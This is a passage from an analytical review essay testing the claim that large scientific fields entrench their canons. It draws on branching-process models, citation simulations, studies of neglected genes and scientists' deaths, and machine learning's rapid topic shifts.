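where r is the rate at which new competitors arrive divided by the rate at which existing groups grow. Only when r is practically zero does m reach 1. Adding up the generations gives an average avalanche of 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m), or 1 + 1/r. The last column of the table gives the approximate size at which large avalanches begin to disappear, assuming that the number of further topplings follows a Poisson distribution.

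| r | m | Average size | Large avalanches disappear around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 101 | 20,000 |

When competitors arrive ten times as fast relative to growth, the average avalanche shrinks about tenfold, but the upper limit on avalanche size shrinks about a hundredfold. Crowding would therefore mostly remove the rare ideas that could have reached everybody, with little effect on the many that only a few people would have taken up.

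In science, a grain stands for a new paper, and a toppling stands for a researcher who takes up the paper's idea and passes it on. An avalanche is the whole spread of an idea, and if it crosses the pile, the entire field comes to know the idea. The drip rate is the number of papers researchers publish each year, relative to how long an idea takes to spread.

That comparison exposes a problem, because r is a ratio, and a field with more papers also has more researchers to pass ideas on. In Adami and Chu's simplest simulation, organisms fill a grid, and each offspring either copies its parent's type or starts a new one. The value of m depends on how many new types appear for every copy, not on the size of the grid. By analogy, a field that grew tenfold while keeping the same mix of new ideas and follow-up work would have the same m. The average idea would still reach, say, 11 researchers, which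 is 1.1 percent of a field of 1,000 people but about 0.01 percent of a field of 100,000. New ideas could thus stop reaching whole fields simply because the fields had grown, even if the ideas interfered with one another no more than before.

Nobody has tested the analogy on science, though Adami and Chu tested the branching process on digital organisms and fossils. The fossil record of marine animals has 0.115 orders per family, which gives an m of about 0.90. With that value, the formula predicts fairly accurately how many orders contain one family, two families and so on. Their sandpile simulations added grains only slowly, so they did not show what happens even to sand when grains arrive faster. Unlike grains, ideas can also help one another spread. A new instrument might make a neglected theory testable, and both would then spread further than either would have alone.

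Citation records might allow a test. If a researcher could use them to trace who took an idea from whom, they could estimate m as the average number of people who pick up the idea from each user. On Chu and Evans's account, m should be further below 1 in large fields than in small ones.

### A simulated literature

Bao and Teplitskiy (2024), in *A simulation-based analysis of the impact of rhetorical citations in science*, simulated authors choosing references one by one. They distinguish substantive citations, which acknowledge a paper that influenced the author, from rhetorical ones, which support the author's case whether or not the paper had any influence. *Predicting substantive biomedical citations without full text* describes survey data that support this distinction. Researchers rated references they had added early as 50 percent more influential than those they added during peer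 review.

The standard simulation has 600 papers. Each has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, and most are close to 0. A thousand authors then write one paper each, in turn, as follows.

1. The author estimates the quality of all 600 papers at a glance. The estimate is the paper's true quality, plus or minus up to 0.1 for how well it fits the author's interests, plus 0.001 for every citation it already has, plus a small random error.
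2. The author reads the 120 papers with the highest estimates. Reading removes the error and the bonus for citations, leaving quality and fit.
3. The author cites every paper that exceeds a personal standard, as long as there is room. Standards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
4. If the list has fewer than 40 references, the author fills it with the papers that are most useful rhetorically. Usefulness is a personal value, different for each author and paper, plus 0.3 times the paper's apparent quality.

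An author with a standard of 0.5 would find only about nine of the 600 papers good enough, leaving about 31 places to fill. Suppose one candidate has a quality of 0.4, but its 200 citations raise its apparent quality to 0.6. If its personal value to the author is 0.2, its usefulness is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38. An uncited paper with a quality of 0.2 and a personal value of 0.5 has a usefulness of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56, so it gets the place. Rhetorical citing can therefore favour obscure papers. When Bao and Teplitskiy removed rhetorical citing, so that authors cited on quality alone, citations became much more unequal and successive reference lists became far more alike.

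The table shows how the results changed with the size of the literature, the length of reference lists and the number of papers each author reads. The last column gives the number of papers in an author's list that were absent from the previous author's list.

| Papers in the literature | References per list | Papers read | Gini coefficient | Correlation of quality and citations | New papers in each list |
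|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 120 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 22.5 |
| 800 | 40 | 120 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 28.4 |
| 600 | 20 | 120 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 13.1 |
| 600 | 100 | 120 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 60.2 |
| 600 | 40 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 25.5 |
| 600 | 40 | 150 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 26.9 |

In the larger literature, citations were more unequal and a poorer guide to quality, both of which fit the 2021 hypothesis. Chu and Evans also predicted less turnover, but reference lists changed more from one author to the next, which Bao and Teplitskiy call surprising.

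Some of the rise in inequality comes from the larger number of uncited papers. If every author cited the same 40 papers, the Gini coefficient would reach its maximum, which is 0.80 in a literature of 200 papers and 0.95 in one of 800. The simulated coefficient rises from 61 percent of this maximum to 67 percent, a much smaller change than in the raw coefficient.

The rise in turnover depends on the assumption that authors have different interests. In a literature of 200, about 24 papers meet an author's standard of 0.3, and all of them fit into a list of 40. In a literature of 800, about 94 do, so the author has to leave most of them out, and the next author, with other interests, leaves out different ones. When Bao and Teplitskiy made all authors identical, most of this variety disappeared. They report in an earlier version of the study, *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023),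 that papers then tended to end up with either no citations or the maximum of 1,000.

Lists can also differ more when the literature is larger. If authors picked 40 papers at random, an average of 32 would be new to each list in a literature of 200, and 38 in a literature of 800. This increase of six is about the same as in the simulation.

The result is weaker evidence against Chu and Evans than it looks, because the simulation compares two authors' reference lists, not a field's most-cited papers in successive years. If every author cited the same ten classics and 30 other papers of their own choosing, the lists would differ a great deal, but the classics would still be the most cited every year. Chu and Evans's hypothesis is also mostly about what happens to new papers, and in the simulation the papers that the thousand authors write never join the literature, so they cannot enter the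 canon.

In the simulation by Houssard and colleagues, new papers did join, and faster growth made the top fifty more stable. However, the simulated authors had no individual interests and chose papers mainly by citation count. Neither simulation combines varied readers with a steady supply of new papers, as real fields do.

### Longer lists and more reading

Lengthening every reference list from 20 to 100 papers spread citations more evenly and made them a better guide to quality. Authors could not fill the longer lists with the best-known papers alone, so they also cited good papers that were less well known. The number of papers new to each list more than quadrupled, but the lists were five times as long, so the share of new papers fell slightly, from 66 to 60 percent.

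In the simulation, citations become more unequal as a literature grows and less unequal as reference lists lengthen. Real literatures have changed in both ways, so a field could become much larger without its citations becoming more unequal. Longer lists also lower the disruption index, so they could make a field look less disruptive while spreading attention more widely.

Whether longer lists have this effect depends on why authors add the extra references. Chu and Evans think authors cite famous papers as badges. In Bao and Teplitskiy's simulation, authors mostly add papers that suit their own argument. In their checks, raising the weight of apparent quality from 0.3 times that of personal usefulness to an equal weight made citations more unequal and reference lists more alike. Apparent quality includes a bonus for citations, so this change makes the simulated authors more like those Chu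 and Evans describe.

The evidence on real authors slightly favours Bao and Teplitskiy. They cite a study of biomedical papers in which 11.6 percent of references first appeared during peer review, and these tended to be less cited than the rest. However, reviewers may have insisted on some of these references, and an author who wanted to cite a famous paper for its prestige would probably have included it in the first draft, so the references added later would tend to leave out such citations.

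When the simulated authors read 150 papers instead of 50, the Gini coefficient fell only from 0.63 to 0.61. The overload argument implies that the extra reading should help neglected papers, but this result is weak evidence against it. The simulated authors judge quality quite accurately before they read anything, with a typical error of only 0.05, so the additional papers they read are mostly ones they had rightly ranked lower. Chu and Evans are concerned with papers whose value a hurried reader can't see at a glance, and the simulation has hardly any of those.

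## Biomedical research: neglected genes and the deaths of leading scientists

Genetics is unusual because researchers can identify the subjects their field has neglected. Humans have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins, so anyone can count the papers about each gene and see which ones researchers have neglected. In other fields, citation records don't show which subjects researchers have overlooked, because the records cover only papers that were written.

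*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined data on human genes from 36 sources. Five percent of the genes accounted for half of the publications, while 27 percent had never had a full publication. A fixed list of popular genes isn't the same as a fixed canon, because biologists could keep studying the same gene even if every leading paper about it were replaced. But Chu and Evans argue that researchers with too much to read stay close to familiar work, and choosing a familiar gene is one way to do that.

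### Why some genes get more attention

Stoeger and colleagues tried to predict how many papers there were on each of 12,948 genes, using only 430 physical and biological features of the genes. They trained a statistical model on 90 percent of the genes, used it to predict the number of papers on the rest, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of papers.

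| Information given to the model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The 15 most useful features | 0.61 |
| All 430 features | 0.64 |
| Features, and the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| Features, and the number of papers on matching genes in other species | 0.87 |

The 15 most useful features include the gene's length, how much RNA and protein cells make from it, and how sensitive it is to mutations. Geneticists had already suspected that these features affect how easy a gene is to study with older methods. For instance, a protein is easier to detect when cells make a lot of it. But some of these features may also indicate that a gene is important. A gene that does great harm when it fails is both easier to notice and more worth studying. The result in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because researchers probably choose which mouse genes to study for many of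 the same reasons.

The number of papers about a gene up to 2010 was also a good predictor of the number from 2011 to 2015, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Genes that researchers had described by 1991 made up 16 percent of the total but received 49 percent of the attention in 2015, about five times as much per gene as the rest. Even within families of closely related genes, the gene numbered first (such as AKT1) generally had more papers than the second (AKT2). Cumulative advantage would produce this pattern, because the first papers on a gene provide methods and materials that make the next paper easier.

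Popular genes tend to be more important. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to be genes that people can't easily survive without, or to have a known statistical link to a disease or other trait, but they received 13 times as much attention. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that researchers put too much effort into genes they already know well. The comparison suggests this but can't prove it, because attention doesn't necessarily have to rise in proportion to the odds that a gene matters.

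The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, yet for a long time nobody followed this up. Researchers eventually found that it helps stabilise the junctions between cells in the body's linings. Two other genes, IPO9 and ANKRD52, were still mostly uncharacterised in 2018, although they belong to a group of genes that are sensitive to mutation and accessible to experiments. Of the genes without a full publication, 83 percent already had some data that could guide an experiment.

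The same kind of model also predicted how much the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had spent on each gene, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 pieces of information about the genes' known roles in disease raised this only to 0.73, and the disease information alone gave 0.43. A gene's known role in disease therefore predicted its funding less well than how easy it was to study and how early biologists had found its counterparts in other species.

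More recent work suggests that some genes are neglected partly because they are hard to study. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* that the 500 most-studied genes were typically almost four times as active as a random sample from the less-studied half. Little-studied genes were also more often active in only a few tissues, and more of them had appeared recently in evolution. A recent gene may have no counterpart in mice or flies, which rules out the usual animal experiments. Across 17,353 genes, a gene's activity predicted its number of papers better than its evolutionary age did. The little-studied genes had also changed faster during evolution, which could mean that their exact form matters less. A count of neglected genes therefore overstates the number of missed opportunities, although these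 findings don't explain why researchers passed over C1orf106.

### Where neglected genes drop out

Since the completion of the Human Genome Project in 2003, biologists have increasingly used experiments that cover thousands of genes at once. These experiments could have broken the habit of studying mostly well-known genes, because the equipment measures genes regardless of how well known they are. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage at which little-studied genes drop out of the research. The experiments might fail to detect them, researchers might leave them out when writing up the results, or later researchers might ignore them.

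The table covers four types of experiment. For each type, a gene counts as found if at least one study reported a statistically significant result for it.

| Type of experiment | Studies | Genes found | Named in the studies' titles or abstracts | Named in titles or abstracts of later papers citing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing people's genes with their traits | 450 | 1,043 | 413 | 319 |
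| Finding which proteins bind together | 296 | 7,919 | 311 | 407 |
| Measuring changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 692 |
| Disabling genes with CRISPR | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 19 |

The evidence of neglect is in which genes authors named in their abstracts, not in the small numbers in the fourth column, since an abstract has room for only a few genes. In the studies of gene activity, the genes found had previously been studied about as much as human genes in general, but the 161 that authors named had been studied far more. This preference for well-known genes remained when Richardson and colleagues counted only one gene per abstract. Except in the CRISPR studies, it also remained when they measured a gene's popularity using papers from before 2003, so the experiments had not made these genes popular. Authors of later papers mostly showed the same preference or a slightly weaker one.

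This is good evidence that little-studied genes drop out between the experiment and the finished paper, but weaker evidence that they warranted more attention. The 18,295 genes in the third row are more than 90 percent of all human protein-coding genes, and they can't all be strong leads. An author who names a well-known gene may just be choosing the result that is easiest to interpret with existing knowledge.

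The choice resembles overload on a small scale, with a long list of genes rather than papers. But the equipment produces the list, so this could happen even in a field that publishes very little.

Richardson and colleagues also tested 45 possible influences on authors' choices and found that 33 were statistically associated with them. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether the repository Addgene stocked a plasmid for the gene. Plasmids are loops of DNA that researchers can use to put a gene into cells. They make a gene easier to study, but people also make them for genes they are already studying, so the influence probably runs both ways. Tools that work on nearly any protein, such as the AI structure predictor AlphaFold, might avoid this feedback.

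They then built a program that helps scientists pick out little-studied genes from a list of results. An early version led them to *Sfpq*, a gene nobody had investigated in ageing. Cells need it to copy long genes into RNA, which suggested the hypothesis that long genes become less active with age. Data from several species supported the idea. The example shows that a neglected gene can lead to a discovery, although two other groups published the same finding within about three months, presumably without the program.

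### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research.

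They began with papers that each scientist published as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory, in the last five years of life. For each paper, they searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords, and treated the results as a subfield. The search did not use citations or collaborations. For a 1998 paper in *Science* by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, it found 72 related papers. This process produced 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the year of the scientist's death.

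For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each of these papers appeared in the same journal and year as a paper by a scientist who died, had a similar number of authors and citations, and had a senior author within five years of that scientist's age. One match for Herskowitz's paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. Publication trends in the two sets of subfields were similar before the deaths, so the deaths are the most likely reason for any later difference.

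After a scientist's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, both relative to the comparison subfields. Co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the rise among everyone else more than offset the fall. The total rose by about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. Activity in both sets of subfields was declining by this time, so the 8.6 percent rise means that non-collaborators' output fell more slowly than it otherwise would have.

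The additional papers were cited unusually often. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by citations among all biomedical papers from the same year. The next table gives the regression coefficients as percentages.

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators (%) |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3 |
| Second quarter | +1 |
| Third quarter | +3 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13 |
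| 95th to 99th percentile | +26 |
| Top 1 percent | +38 |

Only the last three changes are statistically clear. The estimate for the top 1 percent is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 17 to 61 percent, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. The deaths made room for papers that became some of the most cited in biomedicine.

Most of the new papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but drew on more recent research and on work from outside the subfield. As measured by the disruption index, their papers did not radically displace earlier work.

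Something about the scientist's presence had probably been keeping outsiders away. The number of papers can't easily explain why they entered after the death, because other scientists still had just as much to read, and the comparison subfields had the same general growth in the literature. A newcomer could also have read the 76 papers in an average subfield within a few weeks.

Few of these scientists were in a position to act as gatekeepers in the usual sense, by blocking their rivals' grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH panels that assess grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. In support, they found that non-collaborators published 13 percent more papers after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the scientists,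 and only 4 percent more, a difference that could be due to chance, after the deaths of the others.

Former co-authors may have been more active gatekeepers. Among subfields that had lost a highly cited scientist, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 percent where relatively few of the scientist's co-authors had served on NIH panels, but did not rise where more had served. This comparison is less reliable than the main result, because subfields with well-connected researchers may differ in other ways.

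The study doesn't show that science as a whole speeds up when a leading figure dies. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so they must have moved some of their effort from other subjects, which lost papers that might also have been good. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant scientist might help a young subfield by giving its members shared methods and assumptions.

### Subfields that lose attention suddenly

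An established line of work can also lose its following while its leaders are alive. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (2025), Kang, Danziger, James Evans and colleagues asked whether this is more likely when the people citing the work are close to the people who produced it. They traced 28,504 biomedical subfields built around papers from Azoulay and colleagues' data on eminent scientists.

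The study gave every paper a position in two mathematical spaces. Papers are close together in the scientific space if they have similar subject keywords, and in the social space if their authors belong to the same network of collaborators. Diffusion is the average distance between a subfield's papers and the papers that cite them. A subfield can have thousands of citations but very low social diffusion if nearly all of those citations come from one circle of co-authors.

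A subfield counted as collapsed if the two-year change in its yearly citations was at least 2.64 standard deviations below its own historical average and the loss continued afterwards. For example, if that change averaged zero with a standard deviation of 40, yearly citations would have to fall by about 106 over two years. By 2019, 4,480 subfields (15.7 percent) had collapsed.

Twenty years after their founding papers, 22.5 percent of subfields in the lowest tenth for social diffusion had collapsed, compared with 9.1 percent in the highest tenth. After Kang and colleagues adjusted for factors including the subfield's age, size, growth and citations, the odds of collapse were 74 percent higher for subfields one standard deviation below average social diffusion than for those one standard deviation above it (95 percent confidence interval, 44 to 111 percent). Spread through the scientific space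 also mattered, but less.

In 2002, a team led by Piero Anversa reported evidence of stem cells in the heart that might repair it after a heart attack. The paper received 55 percent of its 887 citations in its first five years, and the people citing it became no more distant from its authors over time. Other laboratories could not reproduce the early findings of this research, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. A paper from 2000 on using the immune system against cancer received only 12 percent of its 2,469 citations in its first five years, but it spread steadily to more distant groups. Two of the field's pioneers won a Nobel Prize in 2018.

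Kang and colleagues suggest that close-knit groups share assumptions, methods and equipment, so their results are less likely to hold up elsewhere. Citations can't confirm this, because researchers may also leave a subfield once they have answered its main question. Subfields were more likely to collapse if eminent scientists had written a larger share of their papers, which fits the idea that fame can inflate interest in a result. However, every subfield in the data started from an eminent scientist's paper, so the study provides little evidence about work that never had a famous backer.

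A line of work is therefore more likely to last if its followers come from many unconnected groups, as the users of Bradford's protein method do, and a large following alone is not enough. Even so, more than three-quarters of the subfields with the narrowest support survived for twenty years. Funding was slow to respond to a collapse, and 83 percent of the collapsed subfields still had papers acknowledging new grants afterwards.

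Narrow support may be becoming more common. Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) quotes researchers who found that new ideas spread much less beyond their original fields than four decades ago, particularly when papers use more technical language. This finding is closest to a decline in scientific diffusion, the weaker predictor of collapse.

### Field size, careers and tools

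None of these studies was designed to measure the effect of field size, but some of their results bear on it. Attention to human genes has been unequal to about the same degree since 2000, although the biomedical literature has grown. This fits the prediction that the most-studied topics in large fields stop changing, but not the prediction that attention is more concentrated in larger fields. Stoeger and colleagues describe the pattern as ossification, citing an early version of Chu and Evans's study. They also found that the share of genes with papers devoted to them alone had been rising at a constant rate. At that rate, it would take at least fifty years to study every gene adequately. The growth in papers has therefore not sped up exploration, though the remaining genes may also be the hardest to study.

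*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (Rodriguez-Esteban, 2022), a study of how scientists combine facts, is less discouraging. It examined pairs of published facts that might lead to a third. For example, one paper reported that the solvent isopropanol increases the activity of the gene NQO1, another connected NQO1 with kidney disease, and a later paper linked isopropanol to kidney disease. Only 0.25 percent of the 6.3 million such pairs led to a published third fact within five years, but this percentage had barely changed over the decades, even though the number of possible pairs had grown enormously.

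Rodriguez-Esteban argues that the percentage would have fallen if scientists were failing to keep up with the literature. He suggests that their concentration on a limited set of genes, drugs and diseases may explain why it did not fall. If so, researchers keep up by ignoring much of what they could study.

Pairs of facts whose papers were two steps apart in the citation network were 2.6 times as likely to lead to a third fact as pairs five steps apart. Scientists may miss facts in distant papers, as overload would predict, but facts in neighbouring papers are also more likely to have a real connection.

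The preprint *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reports a regression in which subfields with more accumulated papers were more likely to collapse, and those with a larger share of recent papers were less likely to. This complicates the link between size and permanence. But accumulated papers are not the same as field size, and these subfields are so small that many could rise and fall without changing the canon of a Web of Science subject.

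Stoeger and colleagues warn that working on an obscure gene may be risky for a young scientist's career. But Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on popular ones. These citation counts may partly overstate the advantage of studying obscure genes, because projects that find nothing may never be published. NIH grants for exploratory or innovative research have not obviously helped, since they were as concentrated on popular genes as the literature in general.

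The evidence that tools and early discoveries influence research is stronger, because a gene's features and history predict much of the attention it gets. The evidence for personal influence is strongest, because only the study of star scientists' deaths shows what happened when a possible cause disappeared. Its data might also allow a test of whether field size matters. If crowding stops new ideas from spreading, a star's death should do less to help outsiders' papers become highly cited in a large subject than in a small one.

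## Machine learning: a very large field whose leading papers changed

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Its researchers have replaced their main methods twice since 2012, even though they publish far more papers than they did a decade ago. If a large number of papers protects a field's canon, machine learning should be one of the hardest fields to change.

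The 2012 change began when a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, won ImageNet, a contest in recognising images. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, soon displaced methods that relied on image features designed by hand. In 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer, a network that relates every word in a text to the others. It displaced recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, and large language models now use it.

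Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, names a few works that reshaped the field: a 2013 method for representing words as numbers, the transformer, papers from 2018 and 2019 on training language models with large amounts of text, and a 2022 paper on improving them with human feedback. None of these existed in 2012, so none were part of the canon then. But the list is one researcher's choice, and it doesn't show which older papers left the canon.

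A yearly ranking of the fifty most-cited papers, like the one Chu and Evans used, would be better evidence. They drew separate trend lines for ten large subjects, including AI, but their data stop in 2014, three years before the transformer was introduced. Most of the recent evidence concerns topics and disruption scores rather than citation rankings.

### How fast the field has grown

*The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports that researchers posted about 100 AI preprints (papers made public before peer review) a year from 1993 to 1999, and about 10,000 a year from 2014 to 2019. Conferences, which matter more than journals in this field, have also grown quickly. Five leading conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, an increase of about 30 percent a year, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and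 Kurban, 2026). For a wider set of 22 conferences, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 15,324 papers in 2021 and 25,538 in 2024.

These counts leave out journal articles and rejected papers. Submissions to ICLR, one of the five conferences, rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, and the conference accepted only about three in ten.

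Growth at this rate shifts reference lists toward recent papers, whatever authors think of older work. If a literature grows by 30 percent a year, papers from the last five years make up 73 percent of everything published (1 − 1.3⁻⁵). At 7 percent a year, roughly the growth rate of science as a whole, they make up 29 percent. An author who picked references at random would therefore cite mostly recent papers in machine learning and mostly older ones in a field growing at 7 percent. Recent references are a sign that researchers are neglecting older work only if they are more recent than random selection would produce.

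### Sudden changes of topic

Khanbayov and Kurban used software to extract keywords from the 80,814 papers that the five conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The table gives the number of papers on two topics and each topic's share of all papers. A paper can belong to both topics. Diffusion models generate images and other data by learning to remove random noise.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
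| All papers | 8,733 | 12,121 | 19,800 |
| Language models | under 340 (under 4%) | 944 (8%) | 3,720 (19%) |
| Diffusion models | 128 (1.5%) | 757 (6%) | 2,101 (11%) |

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew smoothly. The number of papers on it rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so its share of their papers rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 percent.

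At ACL, a conference on language processing, the number of papers labeled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, partly because the label now covers papers that would once have been labeled "pre-trained language models". The table counts every keyword that contains "language model", so the new name doesn't make the topic look newer than it is. The counts don't distinguish researchers who changed their subject from those who changed their tools, such as a translation specialist who now uses a large language model. The number of ACL papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022.

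Of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, only 30 had at least tripled their yearly count by 2025. The conferences more than doubled in size over the same period, so a topic that tripled had raised its share of papers by only about a third. Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether four early signs, including fast recent growth and a presence at three or more conferences, could predict which topics would triple. Only 19 of the 71 topics with all four signs did, though that was twice the rate for topics in general.

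The shift in topics does not establish that the canon changed, because the 2021 hypothesis is about which papers researchers cite. Thousands of new papers on language models could all cite the same 2017 paper, which would make its place in the canon more secure.

### Conflicting disruption scores

In their inventory of disruption studies, Wu and colleagues treat AI research after 2014 as an exception to the general decline in disruptiveness. They rely on a study of 646,100 papers, *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024), which they quote as finding that disruptiveness fell until 2014 and then showed "startling upward trends". But in their abstract, Tang, Li and Yi use that phrase to describe affiliation diversity, which is how much the institutions of a paper's authors differ. They also report that papers with more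 diverse affiliations were slightly less disruptive. Wu and colleagues may have applied the phrase to the wrong quantity, so the exception is doubtful.

Other studies of AI in the inventory report a decline. Kun Tang and colleagues analysed the content of 665,000 papers published from 1961 to 2023 and found that they had become less disruptive. Their measure did not use citations, so longer reference lists can't explain the decline. Likun Cao and Xintong Cai (2026) studied AI patents from 1976 to 2020, found a decline in nearly every category over the last two decades, and concluded that AI had entered a period of consolidation. Their data end before the surge in language models, and companies may patent improvements to a method long after researchers have moved on to another.

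In *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, Lau and Lau, two students at the University of Hong Kong, examined 16,202 papers from four conferences and reported that average disruption fell in 2021, then rose through 2023 and 2024. However, 59 percent of the papers came from CVPR, a computer vision conference. A comparison with Khanbayov and Kurban's counts suggests that the sample includes nearly all of CVPR's papers from those years but only about a fifth of those from NeurIPS and ICML, two general machine-learning conferences. The papers from 2024 had also had little time to collect citations.

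The usual index gave a score to only 35 percent of ICLR papers, so Huang used a newer measure. It represents each paper with two vectors, one based on the work that led to it and one on the work that followed, and scores the paper higher when the vectors point in different directions. The yearly average ranged from 0.823 in 2017 to 0.747 in 2024, which Huang calls essentially flat.

That description understates the gap, which is more than half of the typical spread of scores within a year. But the gap may not reflect a real decline. Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers from 2017 onwards, so papers from 2017 had almost no earlier work in the data to cite, and the newest papers had almost no later papers to cite them. The measure also seems to give low scores to some papers that help redirect a field. It placed a prize-winning 2021 paper on diffusion models in the bottom 27 percent,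 although diffusion models became one of the field's largest topics.

The scores therefore don't show that AI has escaped the general decline. They also don't rule out a change of canon, because a field can replace its leading papers several times while its average paper becomes less disruptive. The few papers at the top of a citation ranking barely affect the average score across tens of thousands of papers.

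### Why new work could still spread

Shared tests are a plausible reason why machine learning's leading papers changed when those of other large fields did not. A test score lets busy researchers judge an unfamiliar method without reading much about it, so they have less need to rely on famous papers. In 2012, vision researchers could see that the winning neural network had made far fewer mistakes than its rivals, even if they were unfamiliar with neural networks or didn't trust the people who built it. A well-known contest also directs researchers' attention to the same result at the same time, which is what Chu and Evans hoped a clearer hierarchy of journals would do.

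Tests can also become part of the canon. Researchers kept citing ImageNet as new image-recognition methods replaced old ones, much as biologists kept citing Bradford's protein method. If most researchers use the same few tests, they will quickly notice a method that improves the scores but may overlook one that does something the tests don't measure. Shared tests would then make methods change faster while researchers kept working on the same problems.

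Easy replication should help for a similar reason. When researchers publish their code and data, another group can often try the method within days. In Piero Anversa's heart stem-cell research, more than fifteen years passed between the early findings and the call for mass retractions. The advantage is smaller for the largest language models, which few groups can afford to train.

Peer review is a less likely explanation. Huang found practically no relationship between reviewers' scores for ICLR submissions and the papers' later disruption scores, with correlations no larger than 0.005. Accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average disruption score. Huang also describes a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same 166 submissions and disagreed on 25.9 percent of them. They would have disagreed on 37.5 percent if each had accepted a quarter of the submissions at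 random. Reviewers in this field don't seem to favor or reject disruptive papers, whereas the overload argument predicts that they would reject them.

Preprints make those decisions matter less, because other researchers can build on a rejected paper that is already online. Huang's comparison partly depends on preprints, because its citation records cover 77 percent of submissions and most of the missing ones are rejected papers that nobody posted as preprints.

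Preprints are also relevant to crowding, which in Adami and Chu's formula depends on how fast new work arrives relative to how fast existing ideas spread. Huang writes that preprints have shortened the time ideas take to spread to months. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, likewise found that the spread of knowledge sped up between 2000 and 2024, based on 106,622 papers from 13 conferences. Nobody has shown that the spread of ideas has kept pace with growth in the number of papers. Preprints also help famous laboratories spread their work.

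### The part played by companies

Concentrated funding could change a canon quickly, because a company can put a large team and many computers behind one idea before the rest of the field accepts it. Li and colleagues found that progress in language processing increasingly comes from large collaborations led by companies. Research on language models surged in the year after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone could see what such a model did by using it.

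Working at a company does not seem to make researchers' papers more disruptive. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million AI papers and 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021. Moves from universities to companies became more common, and the longer researchers stayed in industry, the less cited, disruptive and novel their papers were. Commercial work could be the cause, but companies may also keep their best ideas unpublished.

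HKU Libraries' *Visibility Is Not Disruption* compares papers instead of careers. Purely academic AI papers had a 10.3 percent chance of being among the most disruptive tenth of their year, compared with 7.8 percent for papers with authors from industry. Papers involving industry were more likely to be highly cited, which seems to contradict Jurowetzki and colleagues. Both findings could be right if companies hire researchers who are already famous. These researchers' papers could then get fewer citations after they join a company than before, but still more than the average academic paper.

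If these patterns hold, companies may matter more for making an idea prominent than for finding it, and many of the ideas that depart from earlier work could come from universities. Companies would then help new ideas get noticed in a crowded field, but a few employers would hold much of the influence that Chu and Evans attribute to famous papers.

### Does machine learning refute the 2021 claim?

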